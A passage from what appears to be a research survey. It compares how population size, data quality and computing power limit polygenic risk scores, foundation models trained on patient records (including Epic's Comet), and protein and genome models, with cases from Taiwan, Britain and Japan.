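The curve flattened in the same way when Henches and colleagues studied obesity using only UK Biobank, which has enough people to train and test scores within one fairly uniform cohort. This suggests the flattening isn't just an artefact of how large GWAS combine many smaller ones, where looser definitions or more varied patients could cancel out the benefit of size. For heart disease, they also tried seven definitions of the illness in the Finnish records. Stricter definitions raised accuracy almost in a straight line, while the trend with sample size stayed the same. A country with careful, well-recorded diagnoses can therefore gain accuracy that a country with more but vaguer records doesn't get.

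The researchers looked at only six diseases, which they chose because enough suitable studies existed. This favours common, well-studied illnesses. Based on calculations for diseases that affect 1% or 0.1% of people, prediction of rarer diseases should be much further from levelling off.

### Height, the nearest thing to a finished map

Geneticists have more data on height than on any other trait. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo et al., 2022) combined GWAS data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 independent variants associated with height, in stretches that together cover about 21% of the genome. In people of European ancestry, a score made from just those variants explained 40% of the variance in height, and a score using the full panel of about a million common variants explained 45%. Earlier estimates had put the share of variance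 explained by all common variants at 40% to 50%, so the map is close to complete for Europeans.

*Leveraging functional genomic annotations and genome coverage to improve polygenic prediction* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an R² of 0.40 for height in a Dutch cohort, using a score built with data from 700,000 people. With 5.4 million people, R² was about 5 percentage points higher. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different methods and tested different people, but the formula with h² = 0.5 gives a similar gain, from 0.43 to 0.49.

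Zheng and colleagues got part of their accuracy from better statistics. Their program, SBayesRC, uses about 7 million variants instead of 1 million, and 96 kinds of *annotation*, meaning existing knowledge about what each stretch of DNA does, such as whether it codes for a protein or has barely changed during evolution. Across 28 traits in UK Biobank, adding the extra variants alone improved accuracy by an average of 2.8%, adding the annotations alone improved it by 3.2%, and adding both improved it by 14.2%, because annotations help most when the variant that affects the trait is in the data.

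By the formula, a GWAS of 500,000 people on a trait with h² = 0.5 would have to grow to nearly 1.4 million to achieve the same 14% improvement in prediction. Anyone can use the program, and it needs only the estimated effects from a GWAS, not individual genomes.

### Whole genomes and a higher ceiling

Most GWAS use cheap chips to read selected positions in the genome, then fill in many of the others by *imputation*, a statistical guess based on which variants usually occur together. Imputation works well for common variants but poorly for rare ones. On chromosome 22, which Henches and colleagues used as a sample of the genome, UK Biobank's chip reads 12,968 variants, while full sequencing gave them 503,195 to analyze.

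Researchers used the sequenced genomes of 125,152 people to calculate how much heritability genotyping chips miss. The amount depends on how large the effects of rare variants are, which nobody knows precisely. If rare variants have no larger effects than common ones, the chip alone captures 90% of the heritability, and imputation raises that to 96%. If rare variants have much larger effects, the chip captures 5%, and imputation raises that to 29%. In both cases, better coverage of the variants increases h² in the formula and so raises the maximum accuracy of prediction, which adding participants can't do.

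The likely gain was large for every disease studied except breast cancer, which has low heritability in twins. Much of the gain would come from including imputed variants that researchers usually discard as unreliable. Imputation is least accurate in the protein-coding parts of genes, so sequencing should add most there. Álvarez-Castro, who is arguing for a rival method of his own, cites the same study as evidence that polygenic scores may be nearing a "structural limit", which he blames on the assumption that genetic effects add up. His claim goes further than the study, which found that the scores are close to the limit of the variants they use, and those variants can change.

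Geneticists call the gap between heritability in twins and heritability from measured DNA *missing heritability*. Young (2019), in *Solving the missing heritability problem*, warned that sequencing might not resolve it. Twin studies assume that identical twins' environments are no more alike than those of fraternal twins. If that is wrong, twin studies overstate heritability and make the gap look larger than it is. The ceilings that Henches and colleagues derive from twins could be too high for the same reason.

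Sequencing may also change how much very large cohorts improve prediction. Rare variants are numerous and each occurs in few people, so a study that includes them has many more effects to estimate. Suppose, using invented figures, that sequencing raised the heritability captured from 0.5 to 0.7 but raised M tenfold, to 600,000. The formula then gives an R² of 0.26 at 500,000 people, 0.60 at 5 million and 0.69 at 50 million. Researchers with 500,000 genomes would rely mainly on common variants and stay near 0.40. With 5 million genomes, they could reach 0.60, compared with 0.49 from common variants alone. If the real numbers are similar, a country that sequences millions of people and links their genomes to good medical records would gain more than results from genotyping chips suggest.

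### Traits of the brain still improve

Genetic prediction of psychiatric and behavioural traits is a long way from levelling off. Zhu and colleagues analysed 151 measured traits and 13 diseases. They estimated that mutations at about 1.3% of positions in the genome affect a trait whose genetics acts mainly through cells of the brain and nervous system, compared with about 0.3% for other traits. Because the genetic influence is spread over more positions, each variant has a smaller effect, and a study needs more people to detect it.

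Early GWAS of major depression found little or nothing, but discoveries climbed sharply once the studies became large enough. Zhu and colleagues simulated larger studies and expect the number of variants found to increase faster for brain-related traits than for others, though finding more variants doesn't improve a genetic score by the same proportion. They also cite recent whole-genome estimates in which rare variants account for a relatively large part of the heritability of brain-related traits, so sequencing should matter more for these traits.

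Prediction accuracy has been measured directly for intelligence. *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (van den Berg, Malawsky et al., 2026) reports four overlapping GWAS, of 146,467, 283,418, 455,402 and 490,700 people, and tests the resulting scores in three separate British cohorts whose members had taken cognitive tests. The scores explained more of the variance with each increase in GWAS size. Twin and family studies put the heritability of intelligence at 0.6 to 0.8, while common variants in this study accounted for 0.16 to 0.23. With h² = 0.2, the formula puts a GWAS of 490,700 at about 62% of its ceiling, so one would expect continued gains.

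Researchers can also enlarge a study without recruiting anyone. About 38% of UK Biobank's participants of European ancestry had never taken the reasoning test, so Van den Berg and colleagues estimated their results from 82 other facts about each person. Where both existed, the estimates correlated with the real results at 0.46, compared with about 0.6 between two real tests of the same person. Adding the estimates made the genetic scores 1.15 times as accurate. However, some of the signal probably came from social circumstances rather than reasoning ability, and the researchers would have preferred better tests for everyone.

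It is therefore more plausible that a country could lead through cohort size alone in predicting psychiatric disorders than in predicting height or heart disease. It would need reliable psychiatric diagnoses or test results for millions of people, which are harder to collect than height measurements.

### Why scores lose accuracy across ancestries

The results so far are for people whose ancestry resembles that of the GWAS participants. In the height study, the score explained 45% of the variance in Europeans but only 14% to 24% in people of other ancestries.

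Genetic scores built from European data tend to predict less well in other populations, partly because a GWAS often identifies a variant near the one that affects the trait. Among Europeans, the two may occur together so reliably that either one works in a score. In a population with a different history, they may occur together much less often, which makes the nearby variant a poor substitute.

Differences in variant frequency have a similar effect. A variant with a given effect size creates the most variation in a trait when about half of all copies of the chromosome carry it. If only 5% carry it, it creates about a fifth as much variation, so knowing who has it explains less. Variants that are common in East Asia but rare in Europe may not appear in a European GWAS.

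Yengo and colleagues considered a third possibility, that the variants themselves act differently in different people. They found that effect sizes and the genomic regions involved were similar across ancestries, and concluded that the correlations and frequencies probably explain the loss.

Genetic studies of non-European populations are still much smaller than European ones. *Leveraging global genetics resources to enhance polygenic prediction across ancestrally diverse populations* (Pain, 2025) compared ways of building scores for ten traits, including cholesterol and blood pressure. The median GWAS had about 13,000 people for African ancestry (from a Ugandan study), 147,000 for East Asian ancestry (Biobank Japan) and 297,000 for European ancestry (UK Biobank). For a trait with h² = 0.2, the formula predicts that scores from studies of those sizes would reach about 4%, 33% and 50% of the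 ceiling. The 4% is probably too high, because African populations are more genetically diverse, which makes M larger.

Pain found that the best genetic scores for people of African and East Asian ancestry combined a GWAS of their own population with the European one. The European study is larger, so it measures shared effects more precisely, while the local study corrects for the population's own variant frequencies and correlations between variants. He also showed how to weight the two using only published GWAS results, so a country without a large biobank can use this method too.

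Better methods also improve prediction for people of non-European ancestry. SBayesRC, trained only on Europeans, improved prediction over an older program by 16% in people of South Asian ancestry and by 34% in people of African ancestry. In one comparison for East Asians, SBayesRC with European data alone was 15.9% better than the baseline, while a different program that added Japanese data was 17.4% better. The 34% gain starts from a very low base, and none of these methods predicts as well in other groups as in Europeans.

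### Taiwan's half a million

The Taiwan Precision Medicine Initiative is a test of what one large cohort of a single ancestry can do for a country. *The Taiwan Precision Medicine Initiative provides a cohort for large-scale studies* (2025) describes how Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, and 16 large medical centres recruited 565,390 participants, who gave DNA and access to their past and future medical records. The project reads their DNA with chips designed for people of Han Chinese ancestry, who make up nearly a fifth of humanity. Participants can receive their risk profiles with advice on managing their health.

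The project should let Taiwan match Britain at genetic prediction within its own population for traits that doctors record for nearly everyone. Applying the formula to 565,390 people and h² = 0.2 gives about 65% of the ceiling, compared with 50% for the European GWAS in Pain's comparison. The real figure will be lower wherever records are missing.

The cohort's effective sample size for a particular disease is much smaller than its total enrollment. *Population-specific optimization of polygenic risk scores for breast cancer in East Asians* (2026) describes a study that drew 7,737 breast cancer patients and 38,685 controls from the initiative, for an effective sample size of about 25,800. The largest breast cancer GWAS that Henches and colleagues used, mostly of Europeans, had an effective sample size of 245,620, nearly ten times as large. Taiwanese researchers have good reason to use both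 Taiwanese and European scores, as Pain did, because the first have the right ancestry and the second are based on far more patients. The European results are public, so Taiwan's advantage at home is the Han Chinese data it can add to them.

Taiwan has a second source of such data, the Taiwan Biobank, a separate cohort of volunteers from the general population described in *Polygenic height prediction for the Han Chinese in Taiwan* (2025). One of the biobank's two chips is the same as the initiative's early one, which makes the two cohorts easier to combine. However, combining them will add few patients with uncommon diseases, because Taiwan has only about 23 million people.

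Outside Taiwan, the benefit depends on patients' ancestry rather than their nationality. A score that works for Han Chinese patients in Taipei should work about as well for Han Chinese patients in Shanghai, Singapore or San Francisco. It should do much worse for most patients in Berlin, for whom larger European studies already exist. The losses in accuracy have been measured only for European scores applied to other populations, but differences in the correlations and frequencies of genetic variants should also reduce accuracy in the other direction. The foreign patients with the most to gain from Taiwan's data are therefore in mainland China, whose own cohorts would compete most directly with Taiwan's.

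A Chinese cohort of 10 million could produce the world's best genetic risk scores for Han Chinese patients, especially for diseases that affect fewer than one person in a hundred. It would help Chinese companies much less in selling scores to American or European hospitals.

Drug discovery is different, because a gene that affects a disease in Taiwan usually affects it in Europe too. A GWAS of Han Chinese people can find variants that are too rare in Europe for a European study to detect, and these can point to drug targets for patients everywhere. Once researchers publish a variant, though, companies in any country can work on it.

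## Models trained on patient records: whether data or computing power runs out first

Hospitals hold records on hundreds of millions of people, far more than any biobank has enrolled, so a large population should matter most for models trained on these records. Only a few teams have varied the data and the model separately to see which one limits the predictions, and their results don't all agree.

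### From a patient's history to a forecast

Waxler and colleagues trained the Comet models on Epic's Cosmos pool, with each patient's record written as a chronological list of codes. For an invented 58-year-old woman with diabetes, the list opens with tokens for her sex, her race, her five-year age band and the five-year period in which her records begin. A clinic visit adds one token for its start, one for the department and perhaps one for her complaint. Type 2 diabetes with nerve damage, coded E11.42, becomes two tokens, E11 for the diabetes and 42 for the nerve damage. A metformin prescription takes three tokens, one for diabetes drugs, one for the chemical group and one for metformin itself. Another token closes the visit, and another records that three to six months passed before the next one.

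Splitting the codes in this way keeps the vocabulary down to 7,105 tokens. The average patient's history contains 1,278 tokens. The tokens don't cover doctors' notes, scans, blood pressure readings or allergies, and the model can't distinguish between two patients' results on a test if they fall in the same tenth.

At each point in the list, the model gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The *loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 20% for that token means a loss of 1.61, 40% means 0.92, and 100% means zero. The average loss is the error that scaling laws describe. Waxler and colleagues found that medical forecasts improved as the loss fell, following a smooth S-shaped curve whose steep part came at different points for different tasks.

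To make a forecast, the program draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the list and repeats this up to 2,000 times. Some tokens represent elapsed time. A token for three to six months moves the simulation forward by about 4.2 months, the geometric mean of three and six. Suppose the program simulates 80 futures for a patient. She has a stroke within three years in 12 of them, 60 run past three years without a stroke, and 8 reach the token limit before either happens. The program drops those 8 and estimates her risk as 12 in 72, or about 17%.

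Forecasting by simulating patients' futures uses a lot of computing power after training. With 60 simulated futures per patient, the smallest risk above zero that the model can estimate is 1 in 60, or 1.7%, which is higher than the true rate of any of the six diseases whose first diagnosis Waxler and colleagues tried to predict. Accuracy rose as they simulated more futures and began to level off at about 64.

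### Where Epic's largest model won and lost

Waxler and colleagues tested Comet on 78 tasks. For 12 of them, which involved predicting the contents of a single visit, there was no specialised model for comparison. For the other 66, they trained specialised models on up to 5 million patient histories per task. The strongest was usually a set of *gradient-boosted decision trees*, a standard program that adds up thousands of small chains of yes-or-no rules. The table shows how often the largest Comet model beat the best specialised model, measured by AUC for yes-or-no outcomes and by average error for numbers of visits and days in hospital.

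| Tasks | Number | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complications and test results in diabetes patients starting a new drug | 14 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Complications in patients with high blood pressure | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Complications in patients with high cholesterol | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Flare-ups of a chronic illness | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| First diagnosis of one of six diseases | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
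| Telling apart similar liver, pancreas, bile-duct or joint diseases | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of visits, length of stay, readmission | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 66 | 42 | 2 | 22 |

Comet's 18 wins at telling similar diseases apart were over specialised models that had been trained for a different task. Waxler and colleagues had trained those models to pick out, for example, future pancreatic cancer patients from patients in general, then tested them on patients who all had diseases of the same family. Most did about as well as chance. Excluding these tasks, Comet won 24 of 48, which is good for a model with no training on any particular task but far from enough to make specialised models obsolete. Waxler and colleagues could not explain the eight losses on high cholesterol. Specialised models also predicted the exact values of blood tests better, probably because Comet's tokens record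 only which tenth a result falls in.

The researchers tested the model on a random tenth of the patient pool, which they had set aside from training. They did not test it on later years or on hospitals outside the pool. Epic now calls the models Curiosity. According to Epic's *About Cosmos*, only approved people at participating organisations can access the underlying records directly. Epic's *A Discussion About Curiosity* (February 2026) described the models as not yet available.

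### The best split of a fixed computing budget

Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model twice as large can process only half as many tokens with the same compute. A very small model can't learn all the patterns in the data, and a very large one processes too few tokens to learn them. If a team trains models of many sizes with the same compute, the curve of loss against model size is U-shaped, and its lowest point marks the best size.

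Waxler and colleagues derived their square-root rule from curves like these. More exactly, the best number of parameters grew in proportion to C^0.520 and the best number of tokens to C^0.512, where C is the compute. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore about 3.3 times as large and is trained on about 3.3 times as many tokens.

Text models have almost the same exponents, but they need far less data for their size. Hoffmann and colleagues, whose 2022 experiments on text established the method, arrived at about 20 tokens per parameter. Waxler and colleagues arrived at about 1,000. At that ratio, the 136 billion tokens in their training records are enough for a model with 136 million parameters. They trained three models:

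| Comet model | Parameters | Tokens processed | Passes through the records | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 62 million | 90 billion | 0.7 | 6.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Medium | 119 million | 160 billion | 1.2 | 2.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Large | 1 billion | 1.7 trillion | 12.5 | 1.4 × 10²² |

Training the medium model had already used every record once. Waxler and colleagues used 60 times as much compute to train the large model, and more than nine-tenths of the tokens it processed were repeats. Its training compute was still only about a twentieth of what OpenAI used for its text model GPT-3 in 2020. So a company with one of the world's largest pools of patient records ran out of new ones at a level of compute that many firms could afford, as people who think data decides the lead would expect.

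The evidence is weaker than it looks, however. The large model beat the medium one on nearly every task (its AUC for readmission was 0.770, against 0.723), so the extra passes may well have been worthwhile. Waxler and colleagues also increased parameters eightfold and tokens tenfold at the same time, so their results can't show how the large model would have performed with a trillion previously unseen tokens, or the medium model with a dozen passes. Performance on most tasks had not levelled off, but it is unclear whether the next improvement would come from more patients or more compute.

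### Experiments that held one of them fixed

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the two shortages as separate terms in one formula:

Loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the loss that remains no matter how large N and D become, and A, B and the exponents come from fitting the formula to experiments. If α is 0.3, making the model ten times as large halves the middle term. Once that term is much smaller than the last one, a larger model barely lowers the loss, and lowering it much further requires more data.

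Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*, tried to make data the only scarce resource. They used the records of about 900,000 of the 1.29 million or so patients in their dataset from NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, for training. They trained more than 80 models, with 0.69 million to 849 million parameters, on 10%, 25%, 50% or all of those 900,000 patients, and let each model train until it stopped improving.

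Gao and colleagues found that training on ten times as many patients raised the average AUC for predicting seven diseases within five years from 0.723 to 0.752. When they used all the patients, enlarging the model from 0.69 million to 2.8 million parameters raised the AUC from 0.706 to 0.748, but a further fiftyfold increase to 144 million added only 0.004. Still larger models did slightly worse, a sign of *overfitting*, in which a model memorises its training patients instead of learning patterns that hold for others. They concluded that more patients would probably help more than a larger model.

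With ten times the patients, though, the model correctly ranks only about three more pairs of patients in every hundred. If every further tenfold increase brought the same gain, moving from a pool of 300 million people, like Cosmos, to one of China's 1.4 billion would raise the AUC by about 0.02. That estimate is probably high, since returns usually shrink.

Better methods brought a larger gain than more patients did. Gao and colleagues' model predicts everything that will happen at a patient's next visit in one step, instead of simulating the future token by token as Comet does. It also gives less weight to diagnoses that recur. A code for high blood pressure reappears at each visit, so a model can lower its loss by copying old diagnoses without getting better at predicting new ones. For diseases within two years, Gao and colleagues' model averaged 0.780, and the best token-by-token model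 averaged 0.662 on the same patients. Ten times as many patients had added only 0.025 over that period. Gao and colleagues built the rival models themselves, and the gap might be narrower with a pool as large as Cosmos.

They also gave patients' histories as text to MedGemma, a general medical language model from Google with 27 billion parameters. It averaged 0.659. MedGemma did not make up for a lack of patient records the way advocates of computing power expect general models to, but it is much weaker than the leading general models of late 2026.

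In *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model*, Aratake, Tosaki and colleagues (2026) trained models of 2.2 million to 101 million parameters on the same insurance claims from 2.3 million patients in Japan. The loss fell with every increase in size. Predictions of new high blood pressure and kidney disease were best at 32 million or 101 million parameters, but predictions of which patients would start two common drugs were best at 11 million. Going from 11 million to 101 million parameters increased training time from 54 hours to 232 without improving the drug predictions. Aratake and colleagues suggest this is because doctors prescribe by guidelines, which a small model can learn.

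### Why studies disagree about the split

Epic's equal split between model size and data does not hold in every study. In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of fixed-budget experiment on records of more than 5 million people in Taiwan and the United States. Their exponents were 0.34 for model size and 0.69 for tokens. In *Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied continuous signals from intensive-care patients, measuring the data in hours. The table shows how each team would use ten times as much compute.

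| Data | Increase in model size | Increase in tokens or hours processed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital records | 3.3 times | 3.3 times | Waxler and colleagues |
| Taiwanese and US records | 2.2 times | 4.9 times | Sun and colleagues |
| Intensive-care signals | 1.2 times | 8.2 times | Li and colleagues |

In each row, the two increases must multiply to roughly ten. To use 100 times the compute, a team would need about 24 times as many tokens under Sun and colleagues' formula and about 11 times as many under Waxler and colleagues'. A country with a growing computing budget would therefore run out of new records sooner under Sun and colleagues' formula.

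The starting ratios of tokens to parameters differ even more. By the six-times rule, Sun and colleagues' recommended model with 1 billion parameters processes about 33 billion tokens, or 33 per parameter, while Epic's largest model processed 1,700 per parameter. At 33 per parameter, a single pass through Epic's records would be enough for a model with about 4 billion parameters, and Epic would not have been short of data. The two ratios aren't quite comparable, because Sun and colleagues gave every medical code its own token and so had a vocabulary of more than 225,000 tokens, while Epic's had 7,105. But the claim that Epic ran out of data depends on Epic's ratio, which may hold only for its way of turning records into tokens.

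Sun and colleagues also tested directly whether repeated data can substitute for new data. They trained a model with 160 million parameters on three different mixtures of 6 billion tokens each, then measured how well it predicted 11 diseases in American patients.

| Training records | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.884 |
| 6 billion different Taiwanese tokens | 0.898 |
| 100 million American tokens, repeated 60 times | 0.910 |
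| 100 million American tokens repeated 30 times, plus 3 billion Taiwanese tokens | 0.912 |

Training on a small set of American records repeated 60 times produced better results for American patients than training on 60 times as much data from Taiwan. Adding Taiwanese records to American ones helped only slightly. The Taiwanese records come from insurance claims between 1996 and 2013, so their age and coding may account for part of the difference. Still, a country can't assume that a huge foreign dataset will serve its patients as well as a modest one of its own.

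The intensive-care signals are the best support for the view that computing power runs out first. Li, Peng and colleagues had 398,204 hours of recordings and trained models on up to 36.3 million hours by going through the recordings about 91 times. Longer training kept improving predictions of events such as sepsis and kidney injury. It also reduced the need for *labelled* patients, those whose outcomes researchers already know and use to fit the final predictor. According to their formula, training a model with 720 million parameters on 36.3 million hours instead of 120,000, about 300 times as many, cuts the number of labelled patients needed for a given accuracy by 61%. Most of the extra hours were repeats, so computing power was replacing patients. By the same formula, adding labelled patients improves accuracy more than the same percentage increase in model size or training hours.

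Whether data or computing power runs out first also depends on how a team trains its models, as research on electrocardiograms (heart traces) shows. Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, trained more than 120 models on 2.3 million traces from 1.6 million patients. Models that learned from the diagnoses attached to each trace soon ran short of data when making predictions for similar patients, so making them larger helped little. Models that learned from the traces alone, for example by filling in hidden heartbeats, improved with both more data and more parameters. On unfamiliar medical tasks, they used extra data up to 16 times as efficiently as the models trained on diagnoses. A country with many traces but few careful diagnoses would do better training on the traces alone.

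### Models that cross borders

Delphi-2M shows how little compute a useful model of this kind can need. Shmatko and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) trained it on the disease histories of about 400,000 UK Biobank participants. They found that the best size for that much data was around 2 million parameters, about 500 times smaller than Epic's largest model. It forecasts more than 1,000 diseases with accuracy comparable to existing single-disease models. When they tested it on 1.9 million people in Denmark without changing its parameters, its predictions held up, though they were somewhat less accurate. Britain and Denmark have similar populations and public health systems, so this was an easy test of whether the model works in another country.

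Moving a model between hospitals that code their records differently is harder. Gao and colleagues tested their New York model on Stanford records, but could match only a quarter of the rows of data to codes the model had been trained on. For new high blood pressure, the model reached an AUC of 0.705 without any Stanford training data, and the best model trained on all the Stanford examples reached 0.718. For pancreatic cancer the gap was wider, at 0.786 against 0.885. Sun and colleagues first translated Stanford's codes into their own system, then trained their model further on a small number of Stanford patients. The resulting model beat one of similar size that other researchers had trained on 2.57 million Stanford patients. A country without a large pool of patient records can therefore adapt a model trained elsewhere, provided that someone matches the codes.

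England has tried to train a model on a national pool of patient records. The model, Foresight, began as a smaller project, published in 2024, that turned the important details in doctors' notes into standard medical concepts and combined them with coded records. Researchers in London then trained a version on de-identified records covering about 57 million people, for research related to COVID-19. In June 2025 NHS England, which runs the country's health service, paused the project after family doctors' representatives objected that nobody had consulted them about this use of their patients' records. The team had the records and the computers but had lost permission to continue.

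## Models of molecules and cells, and general-purpose models used in research

Genetic cohorts and hospital records help predict who will fall ill. Designing a drug requires finding a molecule that binds to a particular protein and changes what that protein does, and records of diagnoses and prescriptions contain almost no information about that. Models for drug design learn from protein and DNA sequences, protein structures and laboratory measurements of cells. Population health data matter mainly earlier, when a company chooses which protein to target.

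### Sequences, structures and measurements

A protein is a chain of amino acids, drawn from 20 common kinds, that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. A protein language model learns to fill in amino acids that are hidden from each chain during training. ESMC, which the American non-profit Biohub released in May 2026, learned this way from 2.8 billion protein sequences, according to Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*.

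Genome models do much the same with DNA. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* describes how one such model, Evo 2, learns to predict the next letter in a sequence. It was trained on 9.3 trillion letters from every branch of life. Any two people's genomes are about 99.9% identical, so sequencing another million people gives such a model little new data, while a newly discovered microbe may add hundreds of unfamiliar genes. A GWAS does benefit from sequencing more people, because it depends on the small differences between them.

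Other models learn from laboratory measurements. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, January 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, which learned from human and mouse data. The model takes a stretch of a million DNA letters and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements, including how active each gene is. Cell models learn from experiments that measure which genes are active in individual cells.

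### AlphaFold and fifty years of shared structures

AlphaFold, also from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Working out one shape by experiment takes months or years, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). By then, laboratories had worked out the shapes of around 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences.

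Those laboratories deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, which the US government has funded continuously since 1971 (Burley, Bhatt and colleagues, 2024, *Updated resources for exploring experimentally-determined PDB structures and Computed Structure Models*). Partner centres in Europe, Japan and China help maintain the archive, and anyone can download all of it for free. *RCSB Protein Data Bank* listed more than 250,000 structures in July 2026. The Japanese centre processes about 21.8% of new entries worldwide, according to *Protein Data Bank Japan*.

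AlphaFold starts predicting a protein's shape by collecting related sequences from other species. When two positions in a sequence touch in the folded protein, a change at one often comes with a compensating change at the other, so comparing the sequences can suggest which parts lie close together. The network uses this information to predict the location of every atom. During training, the program compares the predicted locations with the measured structure and adjusts the network.

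Jumper and colleagues trained their model on protein structures released by the end of April 2018, using 128 of Google's processor cores for about 11 days. They then had the model predict the structures of around 350,000 proteins, kept the predictions it was confident about and trained a new version on these together with the real structures. This improved accuracy considerably without any new experiments.

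In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best team's was 2.8 ångströms. Competing teams could also use the public archive of protein structures, so AlphaFold's lead came mostly from its design.

AlphaFold's accuracy fell sharply when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences for a protein, and barely improved with more than 100. Jumper and colleagues also tried removing two huge databases of sequences, many of them from microbes in soil and seawater. Removing just one database lowered the average score by less than 1 point out of 100, but removing both lowered it by 6.1.

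Liang and Zardecki (2025), in *RCSB Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, write that the work behind the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which went partly to AlphaFold's developers, "depended critically on open access" to the archive. They work for the archive, but AlphaFold was trained on its protein structures, which supports their claim. AlphaFold would have been impossible without those structures, as people who think data decides the lead argue. But no country owned the structures, and producing them did not require a large population.

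### Where larger models stopped improving

Developers hoped that protein models would improve with size as chatbots had. The largest ESMC model has 6 billion parameters and took 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train, according to AlphaNeural's *ESMC 6B*. That is about 17 times as much as Epic's largest patient-record model used, and slightly less than GPT-3 used in 2020. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* introduces ProGen3, which has 46 billion parameters and processed 1.5 trillion amino acids during training. The six-times rule gives 4 × 10²³ FLOP for its training, but the real figure is lower because the model uses only some of its parameters for each amino acid.

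Larger models have not reliably been better at predicting which mutations damage a protein. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, tested six versions of ESM2 (a predecessor of ESMC) ranging from 8 million to 15 billion parameters. They compared the predictions with 154 experiments in which laboratories altered proteins and measured the effects. The version with 650 million parameters predicted the effects more accurately than those with 3 billion and 15 billion.

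To score a mutation, researchers compare the probability that the model gives the usual amino acid with the probability it gives the replacement. If the usual one gets 60%, a replacement that gets 20% looks mild, and one that gets 0.5% looks harmful. A very small model learns too little, so nearly every replacement looks harmless. Because training raises the probability of the amino acids in the natural protein, a very large model gives them almost all the probability, and every replacement looks disastrous.

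Hou and colleagues showed this with PTEN, a protein that helps prevent cancer. The best ESM2 version for PTEN had 150 million parameters, and its ranking of mutations correlated at 0.55 with their measured effect on cell growth. The correlations for the smallest and largest versions were both below 0.3. Across all 154 experiments, predictions were best when the model gave the natural protein's amino acids a probability of about 30%. The loss that scaling laws track can therefore keep falling while the prediction a drug developer wants gets worse. Epic's patient-record models did not have this problem.

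One possible explanation is a shortage of data. *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets* points out that ESM2's developers did not increase the training data as they made the model larger. *ProteomeLM* reported the same kind of shortage in May 2026. Its developers trained models on 160 million proteins from 31,000 organisms, and performance improved as model size increased to 112 million parameters but did not improve further at 328 million.

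*Scaling and Saturation Protein Language Models with Biological Data* trained models on yearly snapshots of a public archive of protein sequences from 2011 to 2024. Predictions improved overall as the archive grew, though some years' additions made them worse.

In a more pessimistic survey, arogozhnikov (2026) puts the plateau at about 1 billion parameters, with a decline beyond 5 billion, and notes that simple methods combining structures with related sequences beat models with billions of parameters. The survey also cites an experiment on one protein family in which a set of laboratory measurements could replace a decade of collecting sequences. *Fitness Landscape for Antibodies 2*, a December 2025 benchmark, found that larger models were no better at predicting how well antibodies bind, whether they clump together or how the body handles them, and only marginally better at predicting heat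 resistance and immune reactions.

Larger models do better at other tasks. ESMFold2, a structure predictor that Biohub built on its largest ESMC model, matches or beats the best systems at predicting how proteins interact, especially antibodies, according to Latent Space. *The DNA dialect*, a January 2026 guide, cites a protein model with 100 billion parameters that came out best after researchers adapted it to particular tasks. ProGen3 showed a similar pattern, according to arogozhnikov. Its accuracy often peaked at about 3 billion parameters, but after further training on the tasks themselves, accuracy usually kept rising with model size. If that pattern holds, extra computing power will mainly help protein designers who also have good experimental measurements.

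Researchers have studied scaling much less for genome models. Evo 2 was trained on trillions of DNA letters, but arogozhnikov notes that it ranks near the bottom of the main mutation leaderboard. In October 2026, *Beyond the Black Box* tested a 7-billion-parameter version on 39 variants of ACVRL1, a gene whose mutations cause a blood-vessel disease. Its AUC was 0.708, compared with 0.935 for AlphaMissense, a Google DeepMind model derived from AlphaFold. Both figures are rough because only 11 of the variants were harmless.

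*AI for Biologists*, a November 2026 review, concludes that biological models are only partly comparable to chatbots. Biology has no fixed vocabulary, and its data come in many unrelated kinds, so new types of data may improve the models more than scale alone.

### Predicting how cells respond

A molecule that fits its protein can still have the wrong effect in a living cell. Drug companies want a model that predicts what happens when a drug or mutation disables a gene, so they can test thousands of ideas on a computer before trying them in the lab.

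The training data come from an experiment called Perturb-seq. Researchers switch off or alter a different gene in each group of cells, then measure which genes are active in each cell. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* describes two standard datasets, which cover 1,092 and 1,543 altered genes, with over 170,000 cells each. Cells with the same gene altered are near-repeats, so each dataset gives a model only about 1,000 to 1,500 distinct examples. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make roughly 200 million possible pairs. Both datasets come from cell lines grown in laboratory dishes.

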